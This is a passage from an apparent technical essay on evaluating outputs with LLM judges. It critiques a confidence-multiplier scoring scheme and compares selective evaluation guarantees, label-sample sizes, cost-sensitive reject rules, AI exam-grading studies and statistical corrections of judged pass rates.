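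Much of the gain may come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues assigned the preferences in the examples at random, AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, compared with 0.642 for the judge's plain token probability. Using real preferences raised it by only another 0.018, to 0.723.

The full system passes items it is unsure about along a chain of judges, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. The procedure sets each judge's threshold using the labelled items that the earlier judges declined to grade. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. To keep the total risk of failure at δ, the procedure allows each judge a risk of δ/3. A person could grade the items that GPT-4 also declines.

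Jung and colleagues tested this with 500 labels and 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how often the accepted grades met the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Target met | Chatbot replies, 85% target: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 grades everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
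| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold at 0.85 to get 85% agreement, as if the confidence were perfectly calibrated, almost never worked on the chatbot replies. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate worked about half the time, as expected when a threshold only just meets the target in the sample. STEF's thresholds therefore seem unreliable, since Arif and Singh also chose the ones that did best in their sample, and they didn't set a target error rate.

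The savings depend on the set-up. With one simulated annotator and a target of 80%, the chain covered 77.6% of the chatbot replies at 21.5% of the cost of asking GPT-4 once about everything. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. The extra annotators raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, so using one seems more cost-effective.

The guarantee applies to the accepted grades as a group, so some kinds of item could still have a much higher error rate. It also concerns agreement with people, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees, warns against reading them as proof of correctness. The labelled items also have to resemble the new ones. When Jung and colleagues took the labelled sample and the test items from different sets of chatbots, the target still held in more than 90%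 of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. The change in chatbots was a mild one, because the users and the kinds of question stayed the same.

Later work has kept this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) points out that better calibration or discrimination doesn't by itself limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends doubtful items to a second mode of evaluation and bounds the combined errors of both modes, but leaves judges without visible token probabilities to future work. The binomial bound doesn't require those probabilities, so a company could apply it to stated confidence today, though it would probably have to accept low coverage.

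### A learned confidence score

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that higher confidence doesn't always mean more agreement with humans. When Llama3-8B judged chatbot replies, raising the threshold on the Simulated Annotators score did not reliably increase agreement.

To fix this, they train a small neural network to produce the confidence. Its input is the judge's probabilities under many different selections of example preferences. Each training pair contains one verdict that matches the human label and one that doesn't, and the network incurs a loss unless it ranks the matching verdict higher by some margin. A wide margin should carry over better to new data but may be impossible to achieve when the labels are noisy, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training.

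The learned score ranked verdicts better in every comparison. For Mistral-7B, AUROC on AlpacaEval was 0.667, compared with 0.582 for Simulated Annotators and 0.563 for stated confidence. The next table shows the effect on a chain of three open models, with a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1.

| Preference data | Target met, simulated | Target met, learned | Coverage, simulated | Coverage, learned |
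|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 36.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot replies) | 90.2% | 92.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 47.6% |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and on two of the four datasets the new method still falls well short of the promised 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. That explanation is doubtful, because the argument for testing thresholds in a fixed order holds even when the error rate rises and falls between them. An unsteady ranking should make the search stop early, which reduces coverage, but it shouldn't make the guarantee fail half the time. When Jin and colleagues used plain token probabilities as the confidence, the target held in 0% of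 runs on HH-RLHF, even though the labelled and test items came from random splits of the same data. Something else in the experiment probably differs from the test as Jung and colleagues defined it.

The learned score also needs a lot of data and computation. It takes about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. With five annotators and five example preferences each, the network's input is defined over 5 × (2⁵ − 1) = 155 selections of examples, and the judge has to run on all of them for each new item. For most companies, collecting more labels would be a simpler way to get a better threshold.

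### How many labels does it take?

The same binomial bound shows how many labels a threshold needs. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the accepted grades are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of *n* grades would contain no errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59, so 59 labelled grades without a single error are enough. Each error in the sample raises the requirement:

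| Errors in the sample | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

These label counts are minimums, and a good judge can easily fail a test that uses so few. A judge with a true error rate of 3% has only a 17% chance of grading 59 items without an error. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 55%. A company that expects its judge to be only a little better than the target should plan for several hundred labels.

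Random labelling is inefficient when a tier is rare. Suppose 1.5% of grades fall in the low tier, about the share of assessments in K-Bench with confidence below 0.7. A random sample of 500 queries would contain only seven or eight low-confidence grades. To get 59 of them, a company would have to label about 3,900 queries on average, or about 4,800 to be 95% sure of getting enough. If Arif and Singh's judge was as confident as those in K-Bench, their lower threshold may be based on very few queries.

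The solution is to let the judge grade everything first, which costs little, and then draw a random sample within each tier. Taking 59 grades from each of three tiers requires 177 labels instead of thousands. Nobody expects the low tier to be 95% accurate, but 59 labels will show roughly how accurate it is. If 60% of the sampled grades are right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 or 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50% from one of 80%, but not 60% from 70%.

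Sampling by tier distorts the overall error rate unless each tier is weighted by its share of all grades. Suppose that the high, moderate and low tiers contain 90%, 8.5% and 1.5% of the grades, and that their error rates are 4%, 15% and 40%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.085 × 15% + 0.015 × 40%, or about 5.5%. Pooling equal samples from the tiers without weights would give almost 20%. Any threshold search that crosses tiers needs the same weights, and the simple binomial bound then no longer applies to the combined sample.

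### Corrected averages can still give wrong pass rates

A company may care more about the share of outputs that pass than about individual grades. Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* that a judge can rank outputs well and still get this share badly wrong. In their example, a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more is acceptable, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rankings are identical, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

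The study used 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, given by people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. These workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. Across 33 combinations of model and prompt, the share that AI judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Shifting each judge's scores so that their average matched the workers' reduced the median error in the acceptance rate from 24.0 to 11.2 percentage points. Shifting and stretching the scores left a median error of 11.6 points, and isotonic regression, which matched the averages almost exactly, left 10.7.

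The reason is that predictions of the average rating are less spread out than the ratings themselves. Suppose that workers would rate 60% of a group of similar responses 8 and the rest 5, and that the judge can't tell which are which. The best prediction for each response is then the average, 6.8, which is below 7, so the predicted acceptance rate is 0% instead of 60%. If the correction instead predicts the *probability* that a worker would give at least 7, each response gets 0.6 and the predicted acceptance rate is 60%. When Lyu and Thompson corrected the acceptance probability directly, the error fell to 0.1 points or less.

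A constant that ignored the judge did just as well, so getting the overall share right isn't evidence that the judge can identify the acceptable responses. After correction, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Part of the remaining variation is disagreement between workers, but how much is unknown because each response has only one rating.

STEF's score tiers could also correlate well with the developers' labels while the share of queries that score at least 75 is far from the share that developers consider correct. The multiplier can widen this gap because it lowers the score of a perfect query from 100 to 80 or 50, depending on the judge's confidence. A company that reports a pass rate should compare it directly with human labels. In Lyu and Thompson's data, choosing the judge with the best ranking led to an average error of 10.5 points in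 the acceptance rate, while choosing the judge with the best acceptance rate on half the tasks led to an error of 5.8 points on the other half.

Correcting the scores can also reduce the differences between them. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three AI judges were stricter than a panel of medical experts, so the researchers used isotonic regression on 330 expert scores to align the judges' scores with the panel's. The correction raised all the judges' scores, but the scale ended at 5, so the top scores had little room to rise and the differences between them shrank. A threshold set on the original scores would need to change after such a correction.

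### Other judges, other labellers

Thresholds that suit one judge can be wrong for another. In the essay study by Corsi and colleagues, STEF's thresholds would typically halve Claude's marks and leave Gemini's unchanged. Yet the average errors of Claude, GPT and Gemini on the test assignments were almost equal, at 7.4, 7.2 and 7.2 marks.

Recalibration would remove this unfairness but wouldn't make the confidence useful. All three models chose the right degree class about 43% of the time, whatever confidence they stated, so any correction fitted to enough labels would change nearly all their confidence values to about 0.43. STEF would then halve every mark they gave.

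Thresholds set at one institution may not suit the same judge at another. With the same prompt design, Claude chose the right degree class for 54.7% of Cambridge assignments but only 36.8% of those from Manchester Metropolitan University. A correction based on the Cambridge labels would make the judge look far more reliable at Manchester Metropolitan than it was.

Disagreement among labellers also affects the thresholds, because a wrong label makes a correct verdict look wrong. Suppose a judge gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 2% of items, and the human labels are wrong on another 4%, independently of the judge. The judge will disagree with the labels on 5.8% of items and miss a 5% target, although it is more accurate than the labellers. The company would then raise the threshold and send more grades to the same labellers whose errors caused the judge to miss the target.

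Labelling mistakes are easiest to deal with when several people grade the same item. Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels for each of 600 pairs of chatbot replies. On the pairs their system declined to grade, an average of 81.5% of labellers sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it graded. Low confidence therefore partly reflected real differences of opinion. On pairs like those the system declined, a judge that always matched the majority would still disagree with a single labeller almost a fifth of the time, so it couldn't meet a 95% target with one label per item. Arif and Singh don't say how many developers labelled each query. Having two developers label even a small part of the sample would show what level of agreement is realistic.

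A new version of the judge model needs new thresholds, because its 0.85 may not mean the same as the old version's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this with eight judges, including four successive releases of the same model, MiniMax-M2 to M2.7. A new prompt can matter just as much. Lyu and Thompson gave one fine-tuned model two prompts. It accepted 92.0% of responses when it scored them one at a time, but 49.8% when it saw some rated examples and scored several responses together. The workers accepted 60.7% of the same responses.

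Redoing the thresholds takes less work than setting them the first time, because a developer's label describes the query and remains valid whichever judge grades it. The company can run the new judge on the old labelled queries and repeat the threshold search. But the new judge will probably report low confidence on different queries, so its low tier may contain few labelled ones. The company would then have to label more queries in that tier before it could trust the lower threshold.

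## When is it right to mark down an uncertain grade?

Arif and Singh defend STEF's penalty by arguing that a high score for a wrong query does more damage than an overly cautious score for a right one. This is plausible for monitoring. Under their action table, nobody looks at a query that scores 90 or more, so a wrong query with that score can feed bad figures into a company's reports for months. If a correct query scores 50, a developer spends a few minutes checking it and finds that it is fine.

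The same asymmetry appears in exam grading and banking. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, saw their AI grader give full points for a wrong reaction equation, and they note that students don't usually complain about points they didn't earn. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it far more than annoying a customer. So an output that is probably good may still not deserve to pass. It is harder to decide how probable is enough, and whether lowering the score is the best response to doubt.

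### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that an output is good, *C<sub>FP</sub>* the cost of a false positive and *C<sub>FN</sub>* the cost of a false negative. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C<sub>FP</sub>*, and failing it has an expected cost of *pC<sub>FN</sub>*. Passing is at least as cheap if

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

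If both errors are equally bad, the output should pass when *p* is at least 0.5. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so a company doesn't have to work out how bad either error is on its own.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a false positive must be than a false negative to justify a given threshold. Suppose STEF's judge is well calibrated and calls a flawless query "Correct". With a pass mark of 90, the query passes only if the judge's confidence is at least 0.85, which makes sense if a false positive is 5.7 times as bad as a false negative. With a pass mark of 75, the minimum confidence falls to 0.65, which implies a ratio of 1.9. With a pass mark of 50, the query always passes, so the penalty never changes the decision. Arif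 and Singh give no ratio, so it is unclear which of these they had in mind.

The same rule can also make grading more lenient. Suppose an exam office considers an undeserved fail four times as bad as an undeserved pass. The threshold then drops to 0.2. If the judge marks an answer as wrong with a confidence of 0.7, the answer has a 30% chance of being right, which is above the threshold, so it should pass. A confidence multiplier can't turn the fail into a pass, because it never raises a score.

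Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and criticises the cost table of a well-known bank loan dataset for this. The table lists a cost of 1 for turning down a good customer and 0 for turning down a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. The argument for STEF's penalty can lead to a similar mistake. If a low score always leads to a check, the check costs the same amount, *k*, whether the query is good or bad. Let *L* be the damage from an unnoticed bad query. Passing the query then costs no more than checking it when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *k*, so the threshold is 1 − *k*/*L*. If the damage is four times the cost of a check, the threshold is 0.75, not 0.8.

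The difference between 0.75 and 0.8 is small, but the reason for it is important. A low score that only prompts someone to check isn't really a failing grade, so the rule needs three options.

### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a system that can decline to classify a doubtful case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for a loss of 1 for each wrong verdict and a fixed loss *r*, below 0.5, for each declined case. The system should decline whenever its most likely verdict has a probability of 1 − *r* or less. With *r* = 0.2, an output passes if *p*, the probability that it should pass, is above 0.8, fails if *p* is below 0.2, and goes to a person otherwise.

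If the two errors have different costs, the same reasoning gives two separate limits. Passing has a lower expected cost than escalating if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*C<sub>FP</sub>*, and failing has a lower expected cost than escalating if *p* is below *r*/*C<sub>FN</sub>*. The table shows the expected costs when a false positive costs 4, a false negative 1 and a check 0.5.

| Chance that the output is good | Pass | Fail | Escalate | Best choice |
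|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Escalate |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Escalate |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Fail |

If the only options are pass and fail, the output at 0.60 should fail, as a supporter of the penalty would say. If a person can check it, failing it outright is a small mistake. With these losses, escalating at least some outputs is worthwhile as long as the loss assigned to a check is below 0.8. Above that, only pass and fail are worth using.

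The calculation assumes the reviewer is always right. In the chemistry exam, a teaching assistant apparently misread the symbol Ti as Tl and gave full credit for a wrong answer that the AI had correctly rejected. If reviewers often make such errors, the calculation has to include the expected harm from them when weighing whether to check a grade.

A bigger difficulty is that Chow's rule needs the true value of *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that such probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For an AI judge, this would mean one confidence threshold for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" ones, whereas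 STEF uses the same pair of thresholds for both.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the limit it falls on. If a check costs 0.2, the rule treats an output with an 88% chance of being good the same as one with a 96% chance. This helps when the judge's numbers are slightly off, but not when it is highly confident in its wrong verdicts, as GPT-4.1 seems to have been in ConfProBench. For classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but still rank the cases correctly, Elkan recommends finding the equivalent cut-off from data. For a judge, that means setting the threshold against human labels.

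### What multiplication assumes about wrong grades

The cost argument is about decisions, but a multiplier changes the score itself. One could defend the lower number as a better estimate of what the output deserves. Suppose the judge gives a score *s*, and there is a probability *c* that this score is right. Let *m* be the mean true score when it is wrong. The expected true score is then

$$E = c\,s + (1-c)\,m$$

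Multiplying the score by *c* keeps only the first term, which amounts to assuming that *m* is zero. Suppose the judge gives a query 50 points with a confidence of 0.6, and that when such a grade is wrong, the query deserves 80 on average. The expected score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62, so the judge's doubt is a reason to raise the score, but multiplication lowers it to 30.

On a pass/fail item, the correct score if the judge is wrong (*m*) is zero for a pass and full marks for a fail, so a linear multiplier suits only passing grades. Whether to mark down a middling grade depends on which way the judge tends to err. If an essay mark of 65 is as likely to be seven points too high as seven too low, the expected mark is still 65, but multiplying it by a confidence of 0.62 gives about 40.

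Even for full marks, *m* can be well above zero if the grader can give partial credit. The chemistry exam allows a rough estimate. When the AI gave full marks for a part of a problem, it was too generous 20% of the time. The average excess over all such parts was 0.12 points, or about 0.6 points for each overmarked part. The exam's 46 parts were worth 60 points in total, an average of 1.3 points each. If the overmarked parts were of average size, they deserved a little more than half marks. On a scale of 100, a full mark with an 80% chance of being right would then have an expected value of about 91, rather than 80.

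STEF's steps sometimes lower a score by more than it would fall if every misgraded query deserved zero. A perfect score with a confidence of 0.64 drops to 50. For 50 to be the expected score, the misgraded queries would have to deserve −39 points on average, on a scale that starts at zero. The final score therefore combines an estimate of quality with an extra penalty for risk. A company may have good reasons to avoid risk, but it can do so by raising the passing threshold, which doesn't change what the score means.

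The company can also measure *m* by having people regrade a sample of items with doubtful grades, then averaging the human scores separately for each grade the judge gave. Replacing each doubtful grade with the matching average would lower some scores and raise others. This method requires human labels, but the same labels can be used to set thresholds.

### A thousand passing grades

Suppose a judge passes 1,000 outputs, of which 850 are good and 150 are bad. Marking down its low-confidence tier would affect 115 of these passes, 85 good and 30 bad.

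If the company fails the whole tier, it removes 30 false positives and creates 85 false negatives. This is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than 85/30, or about 2.8, times as bad as a false negative. The acceptance rule gives the same result, since 85 of the 115 passes (74%) are correct, and a threshold of 0.74 corresponds to a ratio of 2.8.

The next table compares total losses, measured in false negatives. A check counts as half a false negative, and the person who checks is always right.

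| Cost of a false positive | Pass everything | Fail the low tier | Escalate the low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 325 | 297.5 |
| 4 | 600 | 565 | 537.5 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,285 | 1,257.5 |

Failing the tier increases the total loss at a ratio of 2 and reduces it by about 6% at a ratio of 4. Escalation leads to a smaller loss than failing the tier in every row, and would do so until the loss from a check reached about three quarters of the loss from a false negative.

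Neither method saves much, because 120 of the 150 bad outputs passed with higher confidence and are unaffected. The share of good outputs among the remaining passes rises only from 85% to 86.4%. The judge in this example has an AUROC of 0.55 on its passing grades, which is poor. If the low tier instead held 102 good and 60 bad outputs, the AUROC would be 0.64, about what the large models reached on short science answers. Failing the tier would then be worthwhile if passing a bad output did more than 1.7 times as much harm as failing a good one. The penalty is easier to justify when the judge discriminates better, but 90 of the 150 bad outputs would still pass.

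The break-even point also depends on the system the judge is grading. Suppose that system improves, so that 950 of 1,000 passes are good, while the judge still doubts 10% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones. The low tier now contains 95 good outputs and 10 bad ones, and failing them all is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least 9.5 times as harmful as a false negative. A fixed penalty therefore becomes harder to defend as the system gets better, even if the judge doesn't change. Elkan proves a general formula for adjusting a probability when the share of good cases changes.

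### Strict judges and lenient ones

If a judge is too strict, its passing grades will tend to be reliable, so there is less to gain from marking down the uncertain ones. Most of its errors will be among the fails. Several studies of AI exam grading at ETH Zurich describe AI graders like this.

Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, used GPT-4-Turbo to grade a handwritten thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students. They concluded that items the AI marks correct are very likely correct, but that its "incorrect" marks are less certain. They measured doubt by comparing each grade with the one a statistical model predicted from the student's other results and the item's difficulty. They then tested a rule that lets the AI award points but allows only a person to mark an item wrong, which is almost the reverse of STEF's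 penalty. At one setting, this raised R², the share of variation in one set of total points that the other explains, from 0.72 to 0.91, but reduced the share of items graded automatically from 80% to 50%.

Part of that gain may come from how the totals are calculated. They include only accepted items, and this rule accepts only items that the AI marked correct. A student with many accepted items will therefore tend to have a high total from both the AI and the teaching assistants, even if some of the passes are wrong. This makes the R² of 0.91 weaker evidence for the accuracy of single passes than it appears.

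Cvengros and Kortemeyer had OpenAI's o4-mini grade 13,616 answers from 296 students. It gave too few points on 24% of the answers and too many on 14%, with an average error of −0.08 points. Their figures imply that about 28% of the answers given less than a tenth of the marks deserved more. Of the answers given full marks, 20% deserved less. Full marks can only be too high and a zero can only be too low (unless the rubric allows negative points), so an AI that is strict overall can still be too generous with its top grades. Some of the undermarking had mundane causes. In one case, the AI mistook the axis of a diagram for an extra electron.

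In the third study, the grader was lenient on average. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used GPT-5 to grade 342 calculus exams. Their introduction describes AI graders as prone to false negatives, but GPT-5 gave an average of 7.89 points, compared with 7.35 from the teaching assistants. The line they fitted to the totals implies that GPT-5 was generous to students with fewer than about 14 points and strict with those above. It was also too strict about correct work that followed from an earlier mistake, which it generally couldn't award points for.

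This is weak evidence for a general rule about AI judges. All three studies share an author and a university, and the two later ones cite the thermodynamics exam to support the claim that AI graders are too strict. Other studies have found lenient judges. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen 2.5-72B graded short science answers into five categories and was more lenient than the human graders. It often marked partly correct answers as correct, and irrelevant ones as partly correct. The judges in Lyu and Thompson's study of workplace tasks ranged from far too strict to far too lenient.

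Penalizing low confidence is a poor way to correct a lenient judge, because a judge that accepts nearly everything may do so with high confidence, and then the penalty rarely applies. If the judge is too strict, the penalty adds to the error by lowering scores that are already too low. In either case, the company would do better to correct the overall level of the scores against human labels first, and then check how much using the confidence improves them.

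Deng and colleagues also provide a case where marking down doubtful grades would be easier to defend. They ran the judge ten times on each answer and withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. On right-or-wrong verdicts, requiring more agreement raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% and lowered coverage from 98.2% to 85.6%. The additional grades withheld were therefore right only about 52% of the time. If this also held for the passes among them, failing those would be worthwhile once a false positive was 1.1 times as bad as a false negative. They measured doubt by disagreement between runs, not stated confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to any signal of doubt.

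### Escalating the grade or reporting two numbers

Exam grading systems have mostly passed uncertain grades to a human instead of lowering them. Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, let the examiner decide how much scoring error is tolerable. They then set the confidence threshold to match and gave the answers below it to human graders. The error limit applied to the human and machine grades combined, and in most of their tests the error stayed close to it. They assumed that trained graders make no mistakes. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) also uses the teacher's corrections as training data to improve the grader, and marking uncertain grades down would not produce those corrections.

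But escalation is expensive. Cvengros and Kortemeyer put the cost of grading their 296 students' exams at about $2,250 with teaching assistants and $100 with AI. Since they trusted only half of the AI's grades, the combined cost would be about $1,225, not counting scanning or appeals, and nearly all of it would go to the teaching assistants. A company that monitors thousands of queries a day may have enough reviewers for only a small fraction of the doubtful ones.

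STEF already escalates low-confidence grades, though it could do so without changing the scores. Arif and Singh don't say whether a sound query gets its points back after the check. If it doesn't, the low score not only takes a few minutes of a developer's time but also continues to lower the system's average. That would weaken their argument about the harm done by wrong grades, which relies on the check to correct the error.

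Reporting the score and the confidence separately lets each user decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Suppose a query has an 80% chance of being right. An analyst who wants a rough figure and considers a wrong answer twice as bad as a missing one needs only 67%, so can use the query. An accountant who considers it nine times as bad needs 90% and should have someone check the query. A single discounted score can't serve both, because it has one weighting built in and neither user can tell which.

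The best argument for a single score is that people may sort a dashboard by score and ignore the confidence column, so nobody reads a query with a perfect score and low confidence. A penalty at least moves it closer to the low scores that people do read. But a dashboard could sort by the expected cost of leaving each grade alone, which is (1 − *p*)*C<sub>FP</sub>* for a pass and *pC<sub>FN</sub>* for a fail. If *C<sub>FP</sub>* is 4 and *C<sub>FN</sub>* is 1, a pass with an 80% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.8, and a fail with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 0.4. Both would appear above a fail that is almost certainly right, which STEF's score tends to put at the top of the queue.

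If nobody can check the doubtful grades, the only options are to pass or fail them, and a penalty can be the right choice. It is justified for passing grades in a tier whose measured accuracy is below the acceptance threshold. With a ratio of 4, the threshold is 80%, so a penalty is justified for the tier in the invented example, which is 74% accurate. It would not be justified for a tier that is 85% accurate, even if the judge's stated confidence were very low.

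## What does the penalty do to averages, rankings and training?

A developer can check a single penalised score by opening the query, but a company that monitors thousands of queries a day mostly looks at averages. An average of penalised scores mixes the quality of the queries with the judge's confidence in grading them.

Suppose that two text-to-SQL systems both earn a base score of 90 out of 100 on every query. The judge is highly confident about 90% of the first system's queries and 60% of the second's, and moderately confident about the rest. With STEF's multipliers, the two averages are

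$$90 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8) = 88.2 \qquad 90 \times (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.8) = 82.8$$

The 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge's confidence and is about as large as the gap between Agent-A and Agent-B in STEF's published results. The second system would need an average base score of 95.9 to tie with the first. If it averaged 93, its queries would be better than the first system's, but it would still rank lower.

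The average also depends on which queries the judge doubts. For base scores *B* and multipliers *m*,

$$\text{mean}(B \times m) = \text{mean}(B) \times \text{mean}(m) + \text{cov}(B, m)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the judge tends to be more confident about high-scoring queries and negative if it tends to be less confident. Suppose half of a system's queries score 100 and half score 40. If the judge is only moderately confident about the 100s, the average after the penalty is 60. If it is only moderately confident about the 40s, the average is 66. The first case is realistic, since the judges in K-Bench tended to be more confident about worse work.

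Arif and Singh want STEF to detect declines in a system's quality and to compare one version with the next. If a new judge model reports lower confidence, the average can fall by five points even though the queries are as good as before. The same can happen if users start asking questions that are harder to grade. A company can avoid mistaking these drops for a decline in quality by plotting the average base score and the share of low-confidence grades as separate lines.

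### Weighting the scores instead of multiplying them

A *confidence-weighted average* divides by the total confidence instead of the number of items:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

In a confidence-weighted average, a doubtful grade counts for less, but doubt alone doesn't lower the result. Two scores of 80 with confidences of 1 and 0.5 still average 80, whereas multiplying each score by its confidence and then taking a plain average would give 60.

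The weighted average, by contrast, gives too little weight to items that are hard for the judge to grade. If these items are also hard for the systems to answer, the average favors systems that do well on the easy ones. In the next table, each system answers 80 easy queries, which the judge grades with a confidence of 1, and 20 hard ones, which it grades with a confidence of 0.5.

| | Score on easy queries | Score on hard queries | Plain average | Weighted average | Average of multiplied scores |
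|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 80 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| System Y | 95 | 55 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 81.5 |

System X is slightly better overall and much better on hard queries, but System Y scores higher under both methods that use confidence. Weighting makes more sense when several judges grade the same item, because the weights then can't change the mix of items.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

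If the company wants to know what share of its queries are good, it can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct for that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two properties of the judge:

- *Sensitivity*, *q*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
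- *Specificity*, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

Let θ be the true share of good outputs and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes consist of the good outputs it recognises and the bad ones it misses:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. The corrected pass rate is 0.4/0.6, or 66.7%. This matches the judge's results: if 667 outputs are good and 333 are bad, it passes about 600 of the good ones and 100 of the bad ones, for a total of 700.

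The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, so the corrected rate is uncertain. Lee and colleagues provide code for a confidence interval that covers both the sampling of the outputs and the sampling of the labels. With 100 labelled good outputs and 100 labelled bad ones, the results are:

| Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
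| 70% | 66.7% | 57.4% to 76.9% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 74.6% to 94.4% |

The correction lowers the first rate and raises the second. This judge passes too many outputs when fewer than 75% are good and too few when more than 75% are good, because it then has more good outputs to reject by mistake. A confidence multiplier can only lower the result, so it would move a judged rate of 80% in the wrong direction.

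The two methods also differ in that the multiplier uses the judge's stated confidence, while the correction uses only how often the judge turned out to be wrong. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes but states a confidence of 0.7 every time. If 80% of the outputs are good, a linear multiplier gives an average of 56, while the correction leaves the pass rate at 80%.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the labels. Grading an unlimited number of outputs would narrow the first interval only from about ±9.8 points to ±8.5. If the company ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, the margin would be only about ±6.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true pass rate must not be too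 close to 0 or 100%. None of seven judges met this standard on one set of chatbot comparisons, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set.

The correction lets a company reuse its labels. It remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge still passes the same share of good outputs and the same share of bad ones. This may not hold if, for example, a new system writes much longer queries, which the judge grades less accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. The groups could also be tiers of stated confidence. That would make use of the judge's stated confidence without lowering any score, though a rare tier would again need extra labels.

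### When the correction changes a ranking

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the formula preserves the ranking and only widens the gaps between systems. In the example, judged rates of 70% and 80% become 66.7% and 83.3%. Their confidence intervals overlap, but mainly because both depend on the same uncertain error rates. If those error rates are the same for both systems, the second is clearly better.

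The order can change if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Lee and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They estimated the win rates of six chatbots from an AI judge's choices, with and without the correction, on 100 random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method put all six chatbots in the same order as the human votes.

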